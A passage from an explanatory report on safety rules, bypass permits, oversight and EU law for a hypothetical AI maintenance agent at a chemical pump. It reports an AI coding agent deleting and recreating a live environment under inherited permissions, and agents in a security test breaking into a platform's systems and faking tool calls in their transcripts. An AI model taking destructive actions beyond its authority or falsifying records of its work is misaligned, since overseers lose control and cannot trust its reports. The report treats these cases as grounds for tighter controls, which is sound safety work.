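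Retraining was a weak response because it mainly repeated the rule that the operator had just broken, and the interlock offered little protection once an operator ignored that rule. The root causes named by the Board included reliance on a written procedure to control a potentially catastrophic hazard and both owners' failure to act on what they had learned about human error. The Board also pointed out that the interlock would probably not qualify as an independent layer of protection in a formal risk analysis, because its bypass was easy to use and untraceable.

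Locks help only if the rules for their keys are good. By May 2005, Formosa's plant in Delaware City had chained its reactor bottom valves shut with two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control room operator held the other. Plant policy had the control room operator hand over the second key without leaving the control room, so that someone was always there. One day a cleaning operator collected the second key, went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The control room operator never saw the valve, so did not catch the mistake. The keys evidently fitted more than one reactor, so the locks did not prevent it either.

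### How process-safety practice writes a bypass rule

Plants cannot ban bypasses altogether, even after an accident like the one at Illiopolis. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, the British safety regulator's guide for its offshore inspectors, lists start-up, sampling, commissioning and maintenance among the reasons for an override. Testing is another reason. A safety trip can sit unused for years with a hidden fault, so plants have to test it regularly, and a test on running equipment often needs a bypass because the test signal would otherwise shut the plant down. A plant that never allowed overrides would have to stop production for every such test or leave some protections untested.

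People would probably work around such a rule, and nobody would record the bypass or remember to remove it. The oil and gas industry has a more realistic rule. Step Change in Safety's *Life Saving Rules* requires workers to "obtain authorisation before overriding or disabling safety controls". BFPA's *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), a card with the same rule, includes alarms, safety-critical monitoring equipment, guards and interlocks among these controls. The rule is a ban with an exception, and it is short enough for a worker to remember. But the Illiopolis procedure already required authorisation, so a plant needs much more than this rule.

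Most of the remaining rules come from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry. Its first edition, IEC (2003), required operators to learn when to use bypass switches and required procedures to cover extra protection during a bypass. Its chapter on operation and maintenance did not set a maximum bypass duration or require a bypass log. The second edition does both. Steve Elliott, a marketing director at Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software, quotes many of the clauses in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, and Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override* quotes others.

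The pump's vibration trip is in its PLC, outside the safety instrumented system, so the standard would not strictly apply to it. A plant could still borrow its structure for the job that rule 4 made impossible, replacing the vibration sensor while P-101 runs:

| Part of the rule | IEC 61511, second edition | P-101's vibration trip (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Every bypass needs it | The shift supervisor signs a permit for this trip on this pump |
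| Access | Protection against unauthorised use, such as a key lock or password | A key switch in the control room |
| Duration | Operators must know the maximum time | One hour |
| Substitute protection | A hazard analysis must show that it reduces the risk enough | A technician stays at the pump with a handheld vibration meter |
| Functions that stay on | Alarms and manual shutdown | The flow alarm and the stop button |
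| Record | A bypass log and a visible indication | A log entry and a lamp in the control room |
| Restoration | A written procedure for clearing the bypass | The technician tests the new sensor and the trip, and the supervisor closes the permit |

The standard does not specify who authorises a bypass. HSE expects each company to set the level of authorisation in its override strategy. After the explosion, Formosa's three other American PVC plants required a written permit signed by a manager, alternative safeguards, and a new evaluation of each bypass every 24 hours. The Board judged that such a policy, together with physical control of the air hoses, would probably have prevented the deaths at Illiopolis.

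Substitute protection deserves the most thought, because a time limit does little to protect someone standing next to the machine during the permitted hour. With the sensor removed, P-101 has no vibration trip and its agent has no vibration reading, so the plant loses both its automatic stop and its early warning. The technician with the meter has to provide both. If the standby pump is working, it is better to run it for the hour and stop P-101, which makes the bypass unnecessary. IEC 61511 likewise requires designers to minimise the need for bypasses while hazards are present.

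The bypass should also disable as little as possible. HSE distinguishes an override on an input, such as one sensor, from an override on an output, such as the command that stops a motor. Overriding the vibration input leaves P-101's other automatic stops working, while overriding the stop command disables all of them, including any that the person signing the permit has not thought about.

A rule with a time limit must also specify what happens when the time runs out. If the bypass on P-101 ended automatically after an hour and the new sensor was not yet connected, the PLC could stop the pump in the middle of the job. It would be safer for the agent to alert the shift supervisor after 50 minutes, which would give the supervisor ten minutes to extend the permit or arrange a controlled stop. The shift handover must also cover the bypass, since an incoming operator who doesn't know about it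 will assume the trip works.

Rule 4 can now have an exception without giving the agent more power. The agent still may not disable or change a protection, and may not advise anyone to do so without a valid permit. While a permit is open, the agent must show the bypass as active, watch the remaining sensors, and keep reminding people until someone has restored and tested the trip. "Never" remains reasonable for the agent's own commands, because a technician can do this job without the agent touching the trip.

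### An AI agent with an engineer's permissions

No comparable accident involving an AI agent in a physical plant is as well documented, but an incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, raises the same question of who may approve which actions. It happened during maintenance of cloud software and put nobody in physical danger. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from anonymous sources and Amazon itself.

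In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system used by customers in mid-December 2025. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, citing the newspaper, says that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Deleting and recreating an environment can be an ordinary repair in cloud computing, because software can often rebuild it from a stored description, but it was evidently the wrong choice for a system in use. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Amazon never published its internal report. One of the four said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely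 foreseeable".

In the Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the human operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval for the changes, as they normally would have. The newspaper also described a second incident, which The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* links to another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

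Amazon rejects much of this. In a public reply, it attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that Amazon also told journalists that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it may take. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer in the December case had "broader permissions than expected".

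The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. In both, someone had more authority than intended, and Amazon's reply neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests a second reviewer was not required everywhere before.

Amazon is probably right that the access settings most needed repair. If an engineer can delete a live environment alone, a tired engineer may one day do it by hand. Amazon's claim that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" is harder to accept. Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI-caused outage on humans* points out that a person could have made the same error, but none did in this case. Companies often give experienced staff wider permissions than a task needs because they trust them not to use them all. An agent that inherits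 those permissions may lack the caution that made them acceptable. Without the internal report, it is impossible to say whether an engineer would have chosen the same repair.

Kiro's default request for authorisation would not have replaced the missing reviewer either. The person who answers the request is normally the one using the tool, who wants the problem solved and may share the agent's mistaken view of it. Peer review brings in someone who has not been working on the problem. P-101's agent needs the same separation between the person who requests an action and the person who approves it. If a maintenance planner asks the agent to reduce the pump's speed, the planner's approval should not count as the control room's consent.

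### Where to put a ban

A plant can write a ban into a procedure, set it in account permissions, or build it into the equipment. Written bans can cover the most, including advice to a technician, which permissions and interlocks do not restrict, and exceptions that need judgement. But a written ban works only if the worker or agent remembers it, recognises that it applies and decides to comply. For this reason, the risk-analysis method that the Board recommended to Formosa does not count procedures as independent layers of protection. An instruction to a language model should not count as one either, because the same model that has misread a situation also decides whether the instruction applies.

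Permissions don't depend on the agent's judgement. If the agent's account cannot write to P-101's trip setting, the agent cannot raise it, whatever its reasons. Plant staff can list an account's permissions before the agent starts work and check them by attempting a forbidden change on a test system. But people can set permissions too broadly, as Amazon says happened in the December interruption. Copying an engineer's permissions to an agent is especially risky because nobody then decides what the agent needs. Simple permissions also don't change with circumstances, so an account that may delete an environment can do so at the busiest hour of the day. A policy engine that checks each action can take circumstances into account.

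Equipment can enforce a ban even when everyone involved is mistaken. The interlock at D310 responded to the measured pressure, so the operator's belief that the reactor was empty made no difference until he used the hose to bypass it. But an interlock also blocks legitimate work that its designer did not provide for, and eventually the plant adds a bypass. The protection then depends on who can use the bypass and whether others can see that it is in use. Key switches do not fully solve this problem. Elliott notes that someone can use one to bypass the wrong device, and that a switch leaves little record of who used it. He is promoting a software alternative, but the accident in Delaware City supports his point about the wrong device.

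Each of the three can compensate for failures in the others. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, describes a common arrangement in which operators select a bypass on a screen, but the safety system accepts it only if a separate hardwired switch is set to allow bypasses. For P-101, the software would record which trip was off and for how long, while a person would use the key in the control room to decide whether to allow bypasses. If an agent were mistakenly given broad permissions, its bypass commands would have no effect while the switch was off. During the permitted hour, however, the agent might be able to bypass a different trip covered by the same switch, so the plant should still deny the agent's account access to all bypasses.

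## What official guidance and EU law require of industrial AI

A plant that writes rules for an agent can start from texts that governments have published. Nine security agencies issued voluntary advice on AI in OT in December 2025, and it deals directly with systems like P-101's agent. The European Union also has two binding laws that cover AI in industry. Most of their duties for AI do not apply until 2027 or 2028, and probably very few would apply to an agent that only warns of a worn bearing.

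### What the agencies recommend

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with seven partners from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following it is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

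The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. If a system only makes recommendations, the plant can put these through its existing procedure for approving changes. A system that acts on equipment needs more caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI updates the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in machine state to determine when a human steps in.

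Operators should also log each AI component's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine account. If P-101's agent worked under the maintenance planner's account, an investigator could not tell whether the planner or the agent had requested a lower speed.

Two further recommendations concern AI that stops working well. Operators should define safe operating bounds for their equipment, which help them notice when a model has drifted, or become less accurate as conditions changed. They should also set thresholds, such as a minimum level of AI performance, for returning the plant to conventional automation or manual work, a fallback that FirstEnergy's operators needed in 2003.

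Finally, the agencies prefer that plants push data out to the AI instead of giving it standing access to the plant network. The historian would then send vibration readings to P-101's agent, but the agent could not fetch more or submit a request directly, so someone in the control room would have to enter each request. That takes longer, but it removes a route that an attacker could use to reach the pump. It also adds a new risk that the data will stop without the agent detecting it, so the plant would have to specify how often readings should arrive and what the agent must do when one is late.

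### The generator example

To show how to decide whether AI is worth using, the agencies give a fictional assessment of predictive maintenance for an industrial generator. The goal is to detect possible failures 30 days ahead. The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records. It must detect failures reliably with few false alarms, process large amounts of data almost immediately, and use no more than 80% of network bandwidth. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of productivity, improves by 10%.

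The only risk the assessment lists is that the plant might replace equipment too early. It omits the more dangerous error, a failure that the AI does not predict. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed, but a plant that used the example as a template would leave out the risk of unpredicted failures.

The success measures would not reveal the omission either. Suppose a plant has ten generator failures a year, each causing 20 hours of downtime. If the AI predicts three of them and the plant makes each of those repairs in a planned two-hour stop, total downtime falls by 27%, from 200 hours to 146. That meets the target even though the AI missed seven of the ten failures. A better assessment would also set a minimum share of failures that the AI must catch, with a higher minimum for failures that could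 hurt someone.

A claim that false alarms are "rare" also needs a number. The agencies recommend comparing false positives with the base rate of true positives. Suppose the AI checks 20 generators every week and two of them fail in a year. If it raises a false alarm in only 1% of its 1,040 checks that year, staff receive about ten false alarms and at most two correct ones. At least five out of six alarms are false, which is enough for staff to learn to ignore them.

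The assessment also lists the operations team, maintenance staff and the equipment's owners as groups with an interest in the project. It does not specify which of them receives the 30-day warning or who must act on it.

In another example, the agencies describe how to supervise a maintenance system that can only read data. Staff watch a dashboard, keep an audit trail of inputs and outputs, and use statistics to detect outliers in the predicted downtime. These checks are sensible, but the outlier test could miss a frozen sensor. If P-101's sensor froze at 3.1 mm/s, the agent's predictions would be unusually steady, with no outliers to detect. To catch the fault, the test would also need to flag readings that varied too little.

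### Three recommendations as rules for the pump

The recommendations are written for companies, so an agent cannot follow them directly. The table below turns three of them into rules for P-101's agent and the people who work with it. The times and roles are invented.

| Recommendation | Rule for P-101 | What the agencies leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop | The agent must not change the pump's speed unless the shift supervisor approved that change within the past ten minutes. If the supervisor does not answer within five minutes, the agent must alert the control-room operator. | Who approves, how long an approval lasts, and what happens if nobody answers |
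| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | If the agent fails a test or receives no new reading for 30 seconds, a separate program must alert the control-room operator within a minute. A technician must then measure the vibration every hour until the agent passes a test. | Which failures count, who must notice them, what replaces the agent, and when it may return |
| Log AI decisions under a distinct identity | The agent must log every alert and request under its own account within ten seconds. If the log server is down, the agent must send the alert first and log it later. | The deadline, how long to keep the log, who reads it, and what to do if logging fails |

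The agencies reasonably leave these blanks because the same document has to serve a dam and a chemical plant, and an hour without monitoring could be harmless at one and disastrous at the other. But a plant may copy a recommendation into its procedures and treat it as a finished rule. If the procedure only required P-101's agent to keep a human in the loop, the agent could comply by emailing the planner at two in the morning, when the planner would be unlikely to see it.

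The agencies say much more about restricting and supervising AI than about what it must report, to whom and how quickly. This may be because they are security agencies, and most of the companies they name as contributors sell network or security products. A plant that followed every recommendation would still have to write from scratch the rule requiring the pump's AI to raise alerts.

### The 2026 advice on agents

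Six of the nine agencies published further advice in May 2026. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), deals mainly with agents built on large language models and with office and business IT, not plant equipment. Joshi and colleagues cite the agencies to support checking every call.

This matters even more for machinery than for IT, because the machine state can change while the agent is working. Suppose P-101's agent gets permission at 14:00 to lower the pump's speed, and technicians take the standby pump apart at 14:20. If the plant checked the agent's authority only at 14:00, the agent could still lower the speed at 14:30, when the reactor depends on P-101 alone. A second check when the agent requests the change at 14:30 could take the standby pump into account.

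A program that checks each request is also a good place to keep a durable record, since it receives the requests it refuses as well as those it allows. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains that the agent's own memory is not enough because its reasoning, decisions and tool calls disappear when the session ends. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, write about coding agents, but the same is true of an agent that diagnoses pumps. They propose storing session logs where the agent cannot reach them. For P-101, the record of a request should include the machine state at the time, because "lower speed to 80%" may be sensible at 14:00 and dangerous half an hour later.

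### Which industrial systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, dates from 2024. Its main duties on logging and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. An industrial system can become high-risk in two ways.

An AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or pressure equipment, and that product must undergo assessment by an outside body. It is also high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use. For infrastructure, the list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants. The list also covers some AI used to manage workers, including systems that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A maintenance agent that chose technicians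 by their past performance could fall under this heading even if it had no safety function.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The explanatory text excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience.

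P-101's agent is meant to help the plant plan repairs, which looks more like efficiency than safety. If it failed, people would not normally be in danger, because the vibration trip and the safety instrumented system work without it. The failure might ruin a bearing, which arguably endangers property, but the agent would still not be high-risk, because a chemical plant is not on the list and an ordinary pump does not need outside assessment.

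The purpose that counts is the one set by the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. This gives vendors a reason to describe their product as a maintenance tool, even if they expect customers to rely on it for safety. The Act partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to a plant that changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This might happen if a water utility bought a maintenance agent and then made it the only warning before a loss of supply.

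| What the AI does | Probable status | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a chemical plant of worn bearings so that it can plan repairs | Not high-risk | Not applicable |
| Warns a water utility of pump failures that would endanger public health | High-risk, as a safety component in water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Assigns repairs to technicians by their past performance | High-risk, as AI for managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
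| Stops a reactor before its pressure becomes dangerous | High-risk, as a safety component of pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| Learns during operation when to stop a machine to protect people nearby | High-risk, but mainly under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus set these dates because standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market before its date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. It is unclear what counts as a significant change for an agent built on a language model. Replacing the model with a newer one could alter the agent's behaviour more than any other update, so a cautious vendor would assume that doing so ends the exemption.

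One duty does apply to P-101's plant today. Every company that uses AI must take measures to support the AI literacy of its staff and of others who operate the system on its behalf, whether or not the system is high-risk. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. This is unfortunate for contractors, who often do the maintenance and know the plant least well. In *Smart but Safe*, Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer describe the death of an outside technician at Volkswagen's Baunatal plant in 2015. He was setting up a robot inside its protective fence when it pressed him against a metal plate. It was a conventional robot with a configuration error, but an adaptive machine would be even harder for a visitor to predict.

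### Logging, oversight and the duties of the plant

The Act splits its duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer, which is the company that uses the system. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

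The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a trained operator who is not allowed to switch the agent off cannot oversee it properly. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the instructions, and keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Six months could be too short for a pump whose bearing takes a year to wear out, because the first misread signs may be gone from the log by the time the bearing fails.

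Under Article 26, if the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. This rule is fairly complete, but it leaves a gap for monitoring systems. Suspending an AI that controls a machine usually ends the danger, but a machine whose monitoring AI is suspended keeps running with nobody watching it. Article 26 does not require a replacement, so the plant should also follow the CISA recommendation to return to a non-AI system.

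After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the deployer must itself follow Article 73, which governs the provider's reports to the authorities. The pump's rules had no such fallback for the night when the planner didn't answer. As adopted in 2024, Article 73 allows up to 15 days for most reports, while P-101's bearing went from its first alert to a trip in three and a half hours. A plant therefore still needs its own deadlines for stopping an accident in progress, although reports to an authority help to prevent later ones.

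### Duties tied to a role, and duties after a breach

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) sorts the Act's provisions by the kind of logic a computer would need to reason about them. Many of the Act's duties are agentive, meaning that they bind only someone in a particular role. For example, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. A requirement for a quality management system that wasn't assigned to anyone would be incomplete, because everyone could assume that someone else would set it up.

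Article 20 contains a fallback duty. The primary duty is that high-risk systems comply with the Act. A provider with reason to think that its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A person would find nothing odd in this, but simple deontic logic can turn such rules into a contradiction. Let c mean "the system complies" and a mean "the provider takes corrective action". Lawniczak sets out the situation in four statements, which one can write as follows:

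1. O(c): the system must comply.
2. O(if c, then not a): if it complies, the provider must not take corrective action.
3. If not c, then O(a): if it doesn't comply, the provider must take corrective action.
4. Not c: it does not comply.

The first two statements imply O(not a), because in a world where everyone follows the rules there is nothing to correct. The last two imply O(a), so the provider must both act and not act. Reading the second statement as "need not", which Lawniczak acknowledges may be better, removes this conflict. The more general solution is a logic that distinguishes what should ideally happen from what should happen after something goes wrong. Lawniczak used one to encode several of the Act's fallback duties, and automated reasoning tools handled them correctly. Adding roles was harder. Lawniczak tried two approaches, and the more flexible one did not handle fallback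 duties well, although a plant needs both roles and fallback duties at once.

Sometimes the fallback duty belongs to someone other than the party that failed. Under Article 36, if an organisation that certifies AI systems stops meeting its requirements, the authority that approved it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval. This is sensible because an organisation that has already failed may be unable to correct itself. The same reasoning applies to P-101. If the agent is late with an alert, it should still send the alert and report the delay, but if it has crashed, only a separate program or a person can carry out the fallback.

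Lawniczak also points out that the duty in Article 20 applies when the provider believes or has reason to believe that the system does not comply, whether or not it actually complies. Article 26 uses a similar trigger for suspension. Without the words "have reason to", a company could avoid the duty by not looking for problems. AEP's first phone call gave FirstEnergy such a reason. P-101's rules should list what counts as a reason to doubt the agent, such as a vibration reading that hasn't changed for five minutes or a technician's report of a noise that the agent has not mentioned.

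### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a company that makes safety equipment. The Omnibus did not change that date.

Annex III of the regulation, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex III, has rules for control systems that change their own behaviour and work with some autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times. For all control systems, the annex prohibits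 changes to settings that could create a hazard, whether an operator or the machine makes them. A learning controller supplied with a pump, for example, could not be free to raise its own vibration trip from 11 to 15 mm/s.

The limit on the machine's task prohibits actions outside that task but does not cover omissions. A learning system that gradually stopped recognising worn bearings would still be within its defined task. The duty to record safety-related decisions would help investigators reconstruct what happened only if the system had made such a decision.

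P-101's agent probably falls outside these rules because it is separate from the pump's control system, and a language model normally doesn't change after installation unless someone updates it. The rules would more likely cover software that a vendor sold to set the vibration trip by learning from operation. The regulation counts software as a safety component if it is sold separately, serves a safety function and could endanger people by failing. According to the European Parliament, an outside body must assess such components if they evolve through machine learning.

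German accident insurers are stricter. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer report that since 2021 the insurers have required designs that prevent continuously learning systems from making safety-critical decisions. A plant could comply by letting the learning system recommend a new trip setting while a fixed program rejects anything above 11 mm/s. The EU rule leaves more room for innovation, but it relies on an assessor to judge a system that may later behave differently. The German rule seems better for a vibration trip, which already works well with a fixed limit.

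Under the original rules, an AI safety component in a machine would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation directly. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's list where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on creating and keeping logs, human oversight, risk management, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without these requirements for about a year and a half.

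The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. The Machinery Regulation mainly binds those who make, import and sell machines, so a plant that uses a high-risk AI safety component in a machine might have no AI-specific EU duty to monitor the component, suspend its use or report a risk. National workplace law fills part of the gap. German employers, for example, must assess the risks of work equipment before using it and review the assessment regularly, but this general duty is much less precise than Article 26's requirement to inform the provider and suspend use.

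Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer note that an employer who modifies a system may also legally become its manufacturer, and must then assess its conformity. The regulation counts a change, including a software change, as substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs new guards or other protective measures. Letting an agent read the vibration of pump P-101 would probably not qualify, but letting it start and stop the pump while technicians work nearby might.

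### Why a log does not satisfy a duty of oversight

Both laws require records, but records do not prove oversight. Plants may be tempted to treat them as proof because they are easy to produce and show to an inspector. The AI Act covers logging and oversight in separate articles, and a company can fulfil either duty without the other. P-101's agent could record every reading, decision and alert through the night while nobody in the control room knew that the bearing was failing. A supervisor could also watch the agent closely and stop it in time, yet leave no record.

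A log preserves information that someone may read later, whereas oversight requires a person who can understand the system's behaviour and change the outcome in time. Under the Machinery Regulation, for example, the record of safety-related decisions serves only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so nobody has to read it unless an authority asks for it.

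A log can also be misleading. Kainan and Hershman propose digitally signed records for agents, but they note that a signature shows only that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, not that the record is complete or its claims are true. They cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform. The reviewers found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Those agents were in a cybersecurity test, not running a plant, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a maintenance agent would do this. The finding is still a good reason not to let an agent write the only record of its own work. For P-101, the historian and the alarm system can provide independent records of what the sensor measured and which alerts arrived.

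Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so oversight does not have to mean watching the agent all day. For P-101, the rule might read: "At the start of each shift, the shift supervisor must confirm that a test alert reached the control room, and must review every request the agent made and every alert nobody acknowledged during the previous shift. The supervisor may stop the agent at any time, and must then have a technician measure the vibration every hour."

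Even this rule could become a formality over time, with the supervisor signing the form without checking the list. The plant could test for this by occasionally adding a harmless but obviously wrong recommendation, such as replacing a bearing that technicians fitted the day before. If the supervisor signs without noticing it, the plant will know that the review recorded in the log did not really take place.

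## Finding missing rules and contradictions before deployment

The rules a plant derives from official advice for its agent may still leave something out or contradict each other. Two methods can find these faults before the agent starts work. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis, starts from the harm and works back to the rules a plant needs, so it mainly finds missing rules. SLEEC, a rule language from the University of York, lets software compare rules with one another, so it mainly finds contradictions.

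### Four ways a command can be unsafe

STPA has four steps. Analysts list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. A control action is a command, such as "apply the brakes". Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives four ways in which a command can lead to a hazard:

1. The controller does not give it.
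2. The controller gives it in a situation where it is dangerous.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long. This applies only to commands that last for some time, such as braking.

The handbook's main example is an aircraft's automatic brake. Braking is necessary after landing, but during take-off it could send the aircraft off the end of the runway, so analysts have to write down the context along with the command. The context must be the actual situation, not what the controller believes, because the last step of the analysis treats false beliefs as causes. For P-101, analysts should therefore write "The agent does not alert anyone when vibration is high." Writing "when it detects high vibration" would leave out the case where a frozen sensor hides the vibration from the agent.

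Analysts also assume the worst case, so they list an unsafe action even if an existing safeguard would probably prevent the harm. JASA (2025), a Japanese embedded-systems association, advises analysts not to ask at this stage whether an action is realistic, though they may drop an obviously impossible one if they record why. The managers at Illiopolis did the opposite when they dismissed the Baton Rouge release because their own valve had an interlock.

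### Rules for alerting and for slowing the pump

Suppose P-101 has two hazards: the bearing fails before anyone has prepared for it (H1), or the reactor gets less than 80% of its normal cooling flow (H2). The table applies the four questions to two actions: alerting the engineer on shift, and reducing the pump's speed to 70%. Running slower puts less strain on the bearing, but it also cuts the pump's flow to roughly 70%, so the standby pump has to supply the rest. The limits in this example are invented.

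| Action | Unsafe case | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert: not given | Vibration is above 7 mm/s and the engineer does not know (H1) | Duty to alert the engineer above 7 mm/s |
| Alert: given | P-101 started less than 30 seconds ago and is shaking as it always does | Ban on alerting about normal start-up vibration |
| Alert: wrong time | The alert goes out hours after vibration rose (H1) | Duty to alert within 10 seconds |
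| Alert: wrong duration | The agent stops after one message that nobody answered (H1) | Duty to keep alerting until someone acknowledges |
| Slow down: not given | Vibration is above 9 mm/s, the standby pump is available, and P-101 stays at full speed (H1) | Duty to slow the pump |
| Slow down: given | The standby pump is out of service (H2) | Ban on slowing the pump |
| Slow down: wrong order | P-101 slows before the standby pump is running (H2) | Ban on slowing until the standby pump runs |
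| Slow down: wrong duration | P-101 stays slow after the standby pump stops (H2) | Duty to restore the flow |

Each rule requires the opposite of an unsafe case. The agent must give a command if omitting it is dangerous, and must not give it if giving it is dangerous. Cases that are unsafe because of timing or duration lead to rules about deadlines, sequences and when to stop. A command can also be unsafe because it contains the wrong number. For example, a cut to 40% speed might be too much even with the standby pump running.

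The needless start-up alert is not linked to any listed hazard, because it neither damages the bearing nor reduces the flow. According to the handbook, an unsafe action without a hazard may mean that the analysts have missed one. Here the missing hazard is that engineers stop trusting the alerts. Once the plant adds this hazard to the list, it also has to reconsider its other alerts.

An alert is not strictly a control action, because the agent has no authority over the engineer. STPA treats alerts as feedback and examines them in its last step. The handbook notes that confusing feedback with control actions seldom changes the results much. For an agent whose main job is to warn people, it still seems sensible to put alerts through all four questions.

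### The pump's rules in SLEEC

The duty to slow the pump and the ban on slowing it fit together in the table because one analysis produced both. In practice, a maintenance team might write one and a process team the other. SLEEC, a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, is useful for comparing such rules. Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) developed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and present it in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*.

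A SLEEC rule set first defines events, which happen at an instant, and measures, which the agent can read at any time. Each rule then has the form "when trigger then response". The trigger is an event, sometimes with a condition on the measures. "Within" sets a deadline, "unless" adds an exception, and "otherwise" gives a fallback duty for a missed deadline. The pump's four original rules, with the gaps partly filled, might look like this:

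| Original rule | SLEEC style |
|---|---|
| Monitor the vibration | `when ClockTick then ReadVibration within 2 seconds` |
| Alert above 7 mm/s | `when VibrationHigh then AlertEngineer within 10 seconds unless startingUp` |
| (Added: make sure the alert arrives) | `when AlertEngineer then AlertAcknowledged within 5 minutes otherwise AlertOperator` |
| Log decisions | `when AlertEngineer then WriteLog within 10 seconds unless logServerDown then WriteLog within 24 hours` |
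| Never override a protection | No exact equivalent |

SLEEC cannot express "never" because every ban must have a time limit, which prevents a rule from disabling an action permanently. The experts who tried the language raised this as its main constraint. A plant does need a permanent ban on disabling a vibration trip, so it should put that ban in the agent's account permissions. The experts also had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with numbers, which is inconvenient for the writer but very helpful to everyone else.

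Exceptions need care because the agent reads the measures only once, when the trigger occurs. Suppose vibration crosses 7 mm/s during a start and then stays at 8 mm/s for an hour. `startingUp` is true when vibration crosses 7, so the agent has no duty to alert anyone. Vibration does not cross 7 again, so no new duty arises. A better exception would instead require the agent to check the vibration again after 30 seconds and alert the engineer if it is still high.

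### How software finds conflicts and redundancy

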